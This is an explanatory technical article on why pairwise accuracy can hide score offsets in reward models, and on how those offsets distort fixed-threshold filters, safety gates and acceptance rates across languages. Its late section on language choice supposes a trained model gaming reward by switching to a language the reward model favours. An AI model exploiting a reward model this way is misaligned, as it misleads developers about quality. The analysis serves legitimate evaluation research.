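# Why pairwise accuracy can hide miscalibrated scores in reward models

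## What does a reward model's score mean, and how is it tested?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the response's score. Developers of language models build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers also use the scores to choose among several drafts, filter training data and block unsafe output. Choosing among drafts requires only the order of the scores, but blocking output also depends on their level, because a filter compares each score with a fixed number.

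### How preferences become scores

Training starts with comparisons. Human labellers read a prompt and two responses and mark the one they prefer, which gives a trio of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. The developer then takes a language model and adds a small layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. At first that number is arbitrary. Training ties it to the labellers' choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results:

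P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. For each trio the training algorithm computes a loss, a penalty that it tries to make small:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

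The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2. Reducing the average loss over many pairs pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. Both formulas depend only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 0 produce the same probability and loss as scores of 102 and 100.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what the formula assumes about labellers. Each response has a fixed true value for its prompt. Each labeller adds a personal bias to that value and picks whichever response comes out higher, and the differences between these biases follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. On this reading, a large score gap means that labellers would rarely disagree about which response is better, but not that either response is good. Labellers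 can split evenly between two excellent answers to one prompt and between two useless answers to another, and the recorded choices look the same in both cases.

The textbook describes reward models as outputting the probability that an input is "of high quality", although its own formula yields a probability only for a pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends treating single scores mainly as ranking signals unless someone has validated their calibration. Outcome reward models, a niche type for reasoning tasks, are an exception. Their training data label each solution individually as correct or incorrect, so they are trained to output the probability that a solution is correct.

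A large language model (LLM) judge does a similar job without this training. It is a general-purpose LLM that is given a rubric in its prompt and asked for a rating, often a whole number from 1 to 5. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of evaluator across 23 languages. The four judges were given a 1-to-5 rubric in the language of each item. The four reward models received only the instruction and the response, and returned numbers on no fixed scale.

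A judge's rating scale is defined in words. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared judges' ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks with those of people with experience in the occupation. On its nine-point scale, 1 means that a response needs complete rework and 7 means that it is just good enough to use without edits. A judge's 7 therefore has a stated meaning, unlike a reward model's 7, but a developer still has to check whether the judge applies the wording as people do.

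### Pairwise accuracy and the benchmarks

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs for the same prompt in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) based *RewardBench* on this measure and describe it as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Its core data set has 2,985 trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, divided into chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In many of the safety trios, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful text. In the coding trios, the chosen response is a correct program and the rejected one has a bug.

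In the test, the reward model scores the prompt with the chosen response and, separately, with the rejected response. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, and random scoring gets 50%. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a checkable reason behind the preference, such as a wrong fact, because labellers disagree so often on older preference data that accuracy on it reaches at most 60% to 70%. The best model on their first leaderboard scored 96.9% on chat and 76.8% on harder chat.

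Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 23 languages in *M-RewardBench*, with about 2,870 pairs per language and the same accuracy measure. They translated the RewardBench trios with Google Translate, had people evaluate the results, and removed items whose prompts contained several translation errors or ideas specific to English. Zhou and colleagues use this data set to compare languages but describe it as professionally translated by humans. The discrepancy matters to anyone treating the versions as identical in content, because an evaluator can legitimately score a response differently if translation changed its quality.

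Pairwise accuracy can show that an evaluator orders responses badly in a particular language. In the results of Gureja and colleagues, the reward model URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B orders 79.8% of pairs correctly in Spanish but only 64.0% in Hebrew. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, orders between 81.9% and 85.2% correctly in every language on their leaderboard. Pairwise accuracy does not measure whether scores in a language are high or low overall.

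Testing a judge also requires a rule for ties, because a short scale produces them. Lyu and Thompson give half credit for a tie. This matters a lot for Llama-3.3-70B, which gave different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs that the workers rated differently. Its accuracy on those pairs is 63.1% if ties are excluded, but 50.7%, barely better than chance, if they get half credit.

Newer benchmarks make the comparison harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human-written prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a best-of-N test, which a reward model passes only if it scores the winning response above every losing response in a list. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) reports 12 metrics, so pairwise accuracy is not the only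 measure available. But a best-of-N test still checks only the order of responses to one prompt, so a model can pass it regardless of how high or low its scores are overall.

### Cut-offs and acceptance rates

A filter checks each response separately and accepts it if its score is above a chosen threshold. A global threshold is the same for all inputs, whatever their language, topic or source. A group's acceptance rate is the share of its responses that score above the threshold. The acceptance-rate gap is the highest group rate minus the lowest, in percentage points. For example, if a filter accepts 62% of responses in Hindi and 41% in English, with every other language in between, the gap is 21 points.

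In the 23-language study, Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of a held-out set, so about half of all responses pass. The gap then measures how unevenly the passing responses are spread across languages, and it reached 43 points for reward models. Unequal pass rates alone are not enough to establish miscalibration, since one group may contain better responses. The comparison needs parallel data, meaning the same prompts and responses in several versions, such as translations, so that quality should not differ between groups.

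### Order, pairwise calibration and pointwise calibration

Researchers use "accurate" and "calibrated" to describe several properties of an evaluator, and an evaluator can have one of these properties without the others. The simplest is giving the better of two responses to the same prompt the higher score. Pairwise accuracy measures how often this happens, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

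A reward model is pairwise calibrated if its score differences correctly predict how often people prefer one response to another. Among all pairs for which the Bradley-Terry formula gives response A a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer A in 70%, and the same agreement should hold at every other percentage. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) writes this condition as E[Y | q(Z)] = q(Z), where Z is a comparison, q(Z) is the evaluator's probability that the first response is preferred, and Y is 1 if a person prefers it and 0 otherwise. The average is over a particular population of comparisons, so an evaluator that meets the condition on one mix of prompts may fail it on another.

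Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the predicted probabilities into bins, take the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) computed this error for reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model scores four responses per prompt and the predicted probability is the chance that a given response is the best of the four. Models with a lower error tended to be more accurate, but the link was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

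A reward model's calibration can change without affecting its pairwise accuracy. For example, multiplying every score by ten keeps the responses in the same order, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. But a lead of 0.5, which implies a 62% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, becomes a lead of 5, which implies a 99% chance.

Pointwise calibration concerns individual responses. For a judge, it means that responses rated 4 have an average human rating of 4. A reward model's scores have no fixed unit, so calibration instead requires a single curve that converts a score into the chance that the response is acceptable. For a global threshold to be fair, that curve must also hold within each group. If a score of 1 corresponds to a 90% chance of being acceptable in English and a 50% chance in Hindi, a pooled figure of 70% is wrong for both.

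Papers seldom specify which property they mean by "calibrated". *WildReward* (2026) calls a reward model well calibrated if its accuracy on pairs rises with its confidence, and reports 87% accuracy on the half of the pairs with the larger score differences. *InfAlign* (2024) uses the word differently, comparing each score with the response's rank among 100 responses to the same prompt. Neither result is evidence about whether a fixed score cut-off means the same thing across prompts.

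The invented scores below show how the properties differ. Two people-pleasing tasks each have one response that readers would accept and one that they would not. The filter passes any response that scores above 0.

| Prompt | Response | Acceptable to readers? | Score | Passes a cut-off of 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | Covers every main term | Yes | 3.0 | Yes |
| Summarise a contract | Leaves out the cancellation fee | No | 1.0 | Yes |
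| Write a refund email | Clear and correct | Yes | −0.5 | No |
| Write a refund email | Names the wrong order | No | −2.5 | No |

For both prompts, the acceptable response scores 2 points higher, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a 2-point lead into a probability of 0.88. If 88 out of 100 people would choose the acceptable response in each pair, the scores are also pairwise calibrated. Yet the filter passes the unacceptable summary, which leaves out the fee, and blocks the acceptable email.

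Moving the cut-off does not help, because it would have to be 1.0 or above to reject the bad summary and below −0.5 to accept the good email. The summaries score 3.5 points higher than emails of matching quality. An offset is an amount like this, added to every score in a group regardless of the quality of the responses. Here the group is the responses to one prompt, but it could be the responses in one language, on one topic or from one source.

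Lyu and Thompson give a milder example, in which a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge rates the same five 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but at a cut-off of 7 or higher the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none. The judge scores every summary four points too low, so a developer could recover the worker's decisions by lowering the judge's cut-off to 3. In the table, the error differs between prompts, and no single cut-off recovers the right decisions.

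Developers mostly validate evaluators by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the evaluator scores the better of two responses higher. But a filter that applies one threshold to all responses depends on pointwise calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same thing for every prompt and in every language. An evaluator can put the better response first almost every time and still lack this calibration.

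## Why does pairwise accuracy miss a shift in scores?

Pairwise accuracy misses a shift because it only measures which of two responses scores higher. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so any amount the reward model adds to every response to that prompt appears in both scores and cancels. The shift also cancels in the training loss, so ordinary preference training does not remove it.

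### Changes that keep every order

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. For each prompt, choose any positive number a(x) and any number b(x), and define new scores:

r′(x, y) = a(x) · r(x, y) + b(x)

The factor a(x) stretches or compresses the scores for one prompt, and b(x) moves them all up or down together. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the new difference is:

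r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [a(x) · r(x, A) + b(x)] − [a(x) · r(x, B) + b(x)] = a(x) · [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]

The constant b(x) cancels out. Since a(x) is positive, the new difference has the same sign as the old one, so the two responses keep their order and ties remain ties. Pairwise accuracy is therefore the same for the old and new scores.

The mean score for each prompt can still take any value. If the old scores for prompt x have mean m(x), the new ones have mean a(x) · m(x) + b(x), which equals any target t(x) when b(x) = t(x) − a(x) · m(x). The mean for a language or topic is a weighted average of its prompts' means, so choosing the prompt means also sets the group means. An evaluator with 100% pairwise accuracy could therefore have any group means.

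The contract summaries and refund emails from the previous section are a small example of this. Subtracting 3.5 from both summary scores changes them from 3.0 and 1.0 to −0.5 and −2.5, the same scores as the two emails. For both prompts, the acceptable response still scores 2 points higher than the unacceptable one. But a cut-off of −1 now gives the right decision on all four responses, which no single cut-off did before.

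Lyu and Thompson use the same construction for LLM judges. A judge's ratings can shift less on a nine-point scale because they must stay between 1 and 9, but the same problem can occur. In one case, a judge put the responses to a civil engineering task and those to a psychology teaching task in the same order as the workers did. But its average rating was too high on one task and too low on the other, which reversed the verdict on whether most responses to one of the tasks were acceptable. They count over 7,000 such pairs of tasks across 32 judge configurations, a small share of the millions of possible pairings. Each response has only one worker rating, so some cases may come from noise. The structure can therefore occur in real ratings, but there is no evidence here that it is common.

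### Why training leaves the constant free

When a(x) = 1, the only change is the added constant. The difference between two scores then keeps both its size and its sign, so the Bradley-Terry probability and the loss, which depend only on that difference, stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The labels carry information only about these differences, not about the level of the scores.

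*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model. It defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities, so no amount of same-prompt preference data can distinguish them. Statisticians say that f(x) is not identified. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known under-specification of the whole family of models.

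Asking labellers to rank several responses, instead of picking the better of two, does not help. The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The chance that response 1 comes first among K responses is:

exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)]

Adding f(x) to every score multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator by exp(f(x)), which cancels. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives this proof line by line, with Bradley-Terry as the case K = 2. The same cancellation happens at every later step of the ranking.

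Pairwise calibration has the same limitation, because adding b(x) to the scores changes neither the predicted probabilities nor people's choices. If a reward model has zero calibration error on same-prompt pairs, adding 50 points to every score for Hindi prompts leaves that error at zero.

Unlike shifting the scores, stretching them changes the predicted probabilities, as in the earlier example of multiplying every score by ten, and usually changes the loss. Training therefore puts some pressure on a(x) but none on b(x).

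| Measure | Multiply one prompt's scores by a(x) | Add b(x) to one prompt's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Bradley-Terry loss | Can change | Unchanged |
| Pairwise calibration | Can change | Unchanged |
| Acceptance rate at a fixed cut-off | Can change | Can change |

### What an offset does to acceptance rates

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Groups A and B contain the same prompts and responses in two languages. The rejected responses are often the ones a filter should block. Their scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in group A and 5 in group B. The global threshold is 2.5.

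The threshold is half a standard deviation above the mean in group A, where 30.9% of the rejected responses pass, and half a standard deviation below the mean in group B, where 69.1% pass. The acceptance rates differ by 38.3 points before rounding, although the content is identical.

Suppose the chosen response leads the rejected one by 6 points on average in both groups, and these leads are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The evaluator orders a pair correctly if the lead is above zero. Zero is 1.5 standard deviations below the average lead, so pairwise accuracy is 93.3% in both groups. The extra 5 points in group B don't affect accuracy because they raise the scores of the chosen and rejected responses equally.

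The offset would show up in pairwise accuracy if the two responses in a pair came from different groups. If the chosen response is in A and the rejected response is translated into B, the average lead falls from 6 to 1 and accuracy drops to 59.9%. If the languages are swapped, the average lead rises to 11 and accuracy to 99.7%. Benchmarks such as M-RewardBench keep both responses of a pair in one language, so the offset always cancels.

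A short formula gives the gap for other values. Let d be the offset between the two group means and s the standard deviation within each group, and put the threshold halfway between the means. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. The threshold is d/2 above the lower group's mean, so that group's acceptance rate is 1 − Φ(d/(2s)). It is d/2 below the higher group's mean, so that group's rate is Φ(d/(2s)). Subtracting gives:

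gap = 2 · Φ(d/(2s)) − 1

| Offset divided by standard deviation | Acceptance-rate gap |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.9 points |
| 0.5 | 19.7 points |
| 1 | 38.3 points |
| 1.5 | 54.7 points |
| 2 | 68.3 points |

The gap depends only on the ratio of the offset to the spread of scores. An offset of 0.5 is serious for a model whose scores vary by 0.5 and trivial for one whose scores vary by 20. For small offsets, each tenth of a standard deviation adds about 4 points to the gap. By the same formula, the largest gap that Zhou and colleagues report for reward models, 43 points, corresponds to an offset of about 1.1 standard deviations. This estimate is rough because it assumes bell-shaped scores, equal spreads and a threshold halfway between the two languages' average scores.

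The gap in pass rates is widest at the halfway point. A developer who sets the threshold so that half of all responses pass will choose this point if the two groups are equal in size and spread. A stricter threshold narrows the gap in percentage points but increases the ratio between the groups. In the example, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 10 lets through 2.3% of the rejected responses in group A and 15.9% in group B. The gap shrinks to 13.6 points, but a rejected response is now about seven times as likely to pass in group B as in group A, up from just over twice as likely. For a safety filter that should block nearly everything in a harmful category, the ratio is more informative.

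### Unequal spread is a second cause

Groups with the same average score can still have different acceptance rates. Suppose two groups both have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 4.7 in one and 5.92 in the other. At a threshold of 5, 14.4% of responses pass in the narrow group and 19.9% in the wide one, because more of the wide group's scores lie far from the mean. At a threshold of −5, the narrow group has the higher rate, 85.6% compared with 80.1%. At a threshold of 0, half of each group passes.

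Subtracting a constant from one group's scores can equalize the groups' acceptance rates at only one threshold. Lowering every score in the wide group by 1.3 reduces its acceptance rate at a threshold of 5 to 14.4%, equal to the other group's. But at a threshold of −5, its rate falls to 73.4%, and the gap between the groups grows from 5.5 to 12.2 percentage points. Matching the groups at every threshold would require rescaling the scores as well as shifting them.

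Unequal spread can come from a(x). One possible reason is that the Bradley-Terry model assumes labeller biases are equally variable on every prompt, an assumption Sun and colleagues make explicit. If labellers are twice as inconsistent in one language as in another, the same true difference in quality produces choices closer to 50-50. A reward model that predicts those choices correctly must give score differences half as large. Its scores can then be compressed in that language even though its pairwise calibration is perfect.

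The constants can also widen a group by themselves. Suppose b(x) varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 3.6 and is unrelated to the original scores. The variances add, so a group with a standard deviation of 4.7 ends up with one of √(4.7² + 3.6²) = 5.92, the same as the wide group above. Every lead stays the same, so the loss and pairwise calibration do not change.

The spread of scores also matters in practice. Zhou and colleagues find that it differs between languages. Lyu and Thompson report that GPT-OSS-120B rates responses only 0.12 points higher on the nine-point scale than workers do on average, but its acceptance rate is 17.3 percentage points higher. Its ratings are bunched more tightly than the workers', and many are close to the cut-off. A developer who checked only the average would have considered this judge almost unbiased.

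### Does sharing one network keep the levels comparable?

A reasonable objection is that the proof lets b(x) be chosen separately for each prompt, whereas a reward model scores every prompt with the same parameters. Its scores are therefore not arbitrary, and training on millions of comparisons might make their levels consistent across prompts, even though the loss does not require it.

The original Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor its own score, with no shared network linking them. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, explain that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted win probabilities unchanged, so statisticians fix the constant by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero. A unique estimate then exists only if the comparisons are strongly connected, meaning that a chain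 of wins leads from every competitor to every other. If one group of competitors has never met the rest, Wu and colleagues advise analysing the groups separately.

If the teams in two football leagues never play each other, their results cannot show which league is stronger. Prompts in ordinary preference data are like separate leagues, because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. Each prompt's scores can therefore shift by a different constant without changing any of these comparisons, so a convention that fixes one overall constant is not enough.

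Many prompts have only two responses and one comparison between them. Sun and colleagues note that preference data typically contains about N/2 comparisons for N responses. With a single comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's grows, so without a network or some other constraint, even the size of that gap would be undetermined. A reward model can give sensible scores only because the network applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

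Part of what it carries over does affect levels. Consider the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features that the network has already computed:

r(x, y) = α · u(x) + β · v(x, y)

Here u(x) represents features of the prompt alone, such as its language or topic, and v(x, y) represents features of the response, such as whether it is complete. The difference in score between responses A and B to the same prompt is β · [v(x, A) − v(x, B)]. The preference labels determine β, which is the same for every prompt. If a feature measures completeness the same way in English and Hindi, a complete answer gains the same number of points in both. Sharing β therefore provides some comparability across prompts that a table of separate scores would lack.

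The prompt features cancel, so changing α does not change the loss. Training therefore leaves α at its initial value unless something else, such as weight decay, which gradually shrinks all weights, moves it towards zero. In a full reward model, the features also change during training and mix language with content, so α and β do not separate as cleanly. But the loss still does not favour one level of scores over another.

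Even if α were zero, the response features could produce an offset. Suppose a completeness feature is 0.8 for the good answer and 0.2 for the bad one in English, and 1.3 and 0.7 for their Hindi translations. With a weight of 10, the scores are 8 and 2 in English and 13 and 7 in Hindi. The good answer leads by 6 points in both languages, so the model fits the labels equally well in each. The Hindi scores are 5 points higher, but no same-prompt pair would penalise that offset.

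A network's smoothness can also link the scores of different prompts. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, a method for learning how strong a preference is, point out that neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar inputs. If a network learns that A beats B, and C is nearly identical to B, it will probably score A above C as well. By the same reasoning, two paraphrases of an English question should have nearly the same b(x). Smoothness constrains the difference in b(x) between an English question and a Hindi one much less, because their features may be far apart and b(x) can drift gradually between them.

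Kaufmann and colleagues have some evidence that a network trained only on choices learns more than the order of items. In their simulations, where the true values are known, the distances between a standard Bradley-Terry network's scores correlate with the true distances between items. However, they made the training pairs from items with random attributes, so the comparisons were not confined to separate prompts. The result supports the idea that networks learn meaningful distances, but it does not test whether they learn comparable levels from same-prompt pairs. On that question, Kaufmann and colleagues agree with the classical theory and write that if a data set compares poems only with poems and code only with code, comparing scores across the two "is not grounded".

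The theory most favourable to the objection comes from Sun and colleagues. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of known features, and prove that a network trained with enough comparisons recovers it up to a single additive constant. One constant for all prompts would be harmless, because a developer could absorb it into the threshold. But the proof relies on the network predicting preferences accurately, and does not require the two responses in a comparison to share a prompt. If every training pair shares a prompt, accurate predictions determine only the differences within prompts, and the constant can again vary from one prompt to the next. Smoothness does not exclude this, since an offset that changes gradually with language can be as smooth as the true reward.

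Sun and colleagues also define order consistency, a stricter goal than pairwise accuracy. It requires a reward model to put any two responses in the right order, including responses to different prompts. A large offset would violate this requirement, because a poor answer in a favoured language could outscore a good answer in another.

Shared parameters can therefore keep offsets small, but how small depends on the features, the starting weights and the training data. The size of the offsets in a particular model can't be predicted from the algebra. The reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested each use a single network to score all 23 languages, yet every model's average score still differed significantly by language.

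## Which uses of a reward model depend on the absolute score?

Adding the same offset b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x matters only if it can change what a developer does with the scores. The table sorts the main uses by whether it can.

| Use | What each score is compared with | Does b(x) cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of N responses | Other responses to the same prompt | Yes |
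| Reinforcement learning that subtracts each prompt's mean score | The mean for the same prompt | Yes |
| KL-regularised training, at its optimum | Other responses to the same prompt | Yes |
| Comparing two models' average scores on the same prompts | The other model's scores on those prompts | Yes |
| Filtering training data at a fixed score | A fixed number | No |
| Safety gate | A fixed number | No |
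| Limit on average harmfulness during training | A fixed number | Only if the offsets average to zero |
| Sampling until a response reaches a score | A fixed number | No |
| Routing between models by score | A fixed number | No |
| Reporting the share of acceptable outputs | A fixed number | No |

### Why the constant cancels in selection and training

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Adding b(x) raises all N scores equally, so the winner is the same:

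argmax over i of [r(x, yᵢ) + b(x)] = argmax over i of r(x, yᵢ)

Multiplying the scores by a positive factor a(x) does not change the winner either.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean score m(x) from each score. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The offset is in both terms:

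[r(x, yᵢ) + b(x)] − [m(x) + b(x)] = r(x, yᵢ) − m(x)

Subtracting the group's mean score turns scores of 3 and 1 into +1 and −1, and does the same to 103 and 101. The standard version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale factor a(x).

Adding a constant b(x) to every response's score for a prompt also has no effect on average in algorithms that do not subtract a group mean. A basic policy-gradient method multiplies each response's score by the gradient of its log-probability. The constant's average contribution is therefore b(x) times the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. In a small sample the contribution is not exactly zero, and a large constant adds noise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reduces this noise with a second network trained to predict the typical score for each prompt.

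RLHF usually also penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model, which is often the same model before RLHF. For each prompt, training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new response probabilities π(y|x) are from the reference probabilities π_ref(y|x). The optimum is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r(x, y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Adding b(x) to the scores multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β), which cancels. The factor a(x) does not cancel. For example, doubling the scores for one prompt has the same effect as halving β, so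 the model moves further from the reference on that prompt.

### Fixed cut-offs in training methods

If a developer accepts a response only when r(x, y) is above a threshold τ, adding an offset b(x) to the score has the same effect as changing the threshold for that prompt to τ − b(x). A single global threshold therefore effectively varies by prompt.

Filtering training data is the clearest published example. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) generate many responses per prompt with a language model, score them with a reward model and fine-tune the language model on those that score above a cut-off. They then repeat the fine-tuning with higher cut-offs. The scores are normalised to between 0 and 1, and the cut-offs come from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each cut-off applies to all prompts, so if the reward model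 scores every response to one prompt too low, that prompt may contribute nothing at 0.95, while a prompt with inflated scores may contribute even its weaker responses.

ReST was tested on machine translation with a single language pair in each data set, so an offset between languages could not distort the filter, though an offset between source sentences could. A filter with uneven thresholds can still be useful. On German-to-English data, the average reward rose from 70.9 out of 100 after ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after four rounds of filtering, and human raters also judged ReST's translations to be better than the supervised model's.

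A developer using ReST can avoid the problem by keeping the best responses to each prompt instead of all those above a fixed score. For example, *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), a paper on training groups of AI agents, calls ReST "commonly used in post-training", but its own version picks the best attempt among those that follow a reliable sequence of actions.

Another example is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. Its stated goal is to maximise the reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below 0. Because that is hard to guarantee, it limits the average cost instead. The training algorithm maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below.

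For any fixed λ, an offset in the costs cancels, as it does in other reinforcement learning. But the offset also changes the average cost, and therefore λ. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are in Hindi and the cost model scores all Hindi responses 5 points too low. The measured average is then 1 point too low, so training can settle on a model whose true average cost is 1 point above the limit. Since λ is the same for all prompts, the penalty for harmful responses is weaker in English too.

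Later research keeps this design. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the limit as a predefined safety threshold, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents the same constraint with a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) counts a response as harmful if its cost is above 0.

A cost of 0 would have no fixed meaning if the cost model learned only from comparisons. Dai and colleagues therefore also ask labellers whether each response is safe, which it is only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Their loss adds this term for each response:

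−log sigmoid(s · C(y, x))

C is the cost, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. A harmless response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is −2 and 2.13 if its cost is +2. Adding 4 to every cost for a prompt therefore changes the loss, which would not happen if the loss used only comparisons. The labels tie the scale to a boundary between safe and unsafe responses, but the model can still misplace that boundary for some groups.

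### Sampling, routing and reporting

A developer can also generate responses one at a time and stop when one scores above a threshold. In the earlier example of two languages with identical content, 30.9% of the rejected responses pass in one language and 69.1% in the other. If every generated response were like the rejected ones, the developer would need an average of 3.2 responses in the first language and 1.4 in the second. The offset then affects both the amount of computation and the quality of the responses users receive.

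Routing sends easy inputs to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model or a person. If the rule is "use the better model when the cheap model's answer scores below 2", an offset changes how often prompts in each language go to the better model. The offset doesn't affect a rule based on the margin between the top two scores for one prompt, but a(x) still does.

A related kind of routing uses a model's confidence in its verdict instead of a reward score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests cascades in which a classifier-like model checks an output against a rubric and passes uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. Even with ideal confidence thresholds, the cascades gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, which suggests that the benefit of such routing may be small.

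When a report compares two language models on the same prompts, b(x) adds the same amount to both average scores, so the difference between the averages does not change. The difference between their acceptance rates, the shares of responses that score above a cut-off, can change. If one model scores 1.9 and 1.8 on two prompts and the other scores 1.5 on both, a cut-off of 2 gives both models an acceptance rate of 0%. Adding 0.3 to every score raises the first model's rate to 100% and leaves the second's at 0%.

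### How well documented are raw thresholds in deployed systems?

The training methods above specify their cut-offs exactly, but the evidence about deployed products is weaker. Zhou and colleagues write that developers usually set one cut-off to reach a target acceptance rate and apply it broadly, and that global thresholds "remain the default" in deployment. They cite two 2022 papers for the second claim and do not survey deployed systems. One paper is about training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. The other is about Perspective API, which detects toxic text and is not a reward model trained on preferences.

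Many filters may plausibly use one threshold because that is the simplest design, but others may use a threshold for each language, a classifier trained on absolute labels, or several checks in sequence. The 43-point gap that Zhou and colleagues measured shows the effect of applying one threshold to the raw scores of their reward models, not how unevenly current products treat languages.

### When the model can choose the language

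Zhou and colleagues include reward shaping in RLHF among the uses that depend on absolute scores, but by the derivations above, the offset cancels if every response to a prompt is in the same language. If the model can choose which language to answer in, the offset differs between responses to the same prompt, so it can no longer be written as b(x).

Suppose a GRPO group has four equally good responses. Three are in English and score 0, and one is in Hindi and scores 1 because the reward model adds an offset to Hindi responses. The mean is 0.25, so the Hindi response is 0.75 above the mean and each English response is 0.25 below it. Training therefore makes Hindi more likely even though the Hindi response is no better. Best-of-N sampling would also pick the Hindi response.

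In the formula for the optimum of KL-regularised training, adding an offset d to the score of every Hindi response multiplies each one's numerator by exp(d/β), so the odds of answering in Hindi are multiplied by the same factor. With d = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that would otherwise answer in Hindi 5% of the time would do so 28% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the model would answer in Hindi almost always.

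Actual training may stay far from this optimum. If only 1% of responses are in Hindi, about 92% of groups of eight contain none, so they provide no incentive to switch. The incentive also disappears if the developer requires the response to be in the user's language.

Zhou and colleagues write that models "may learn" to gain reward by switching languages, but they did not test this by training a model with reinforcement learning. They also translated the prompt and response together, so their measurements don't show how a reward model scores responses in different languages to the same prompt. It may score a Hindi answer to a Hindi question higher than the same exchange in English, but score a Hindi answer to an English question lower because the user may not be able to read it. A direct test would score responses in several languages to the same English prompt, then check whether training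 changes how often the model uses each language.

### Good agreement overall, poor choices within a prompt

An evaluator can also have the opposite problem, where its score levels are informative but it ranks responses to the same prompt poorly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four responses from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. GPT-5 rated each response separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the ratings with reference scores that came with the data.

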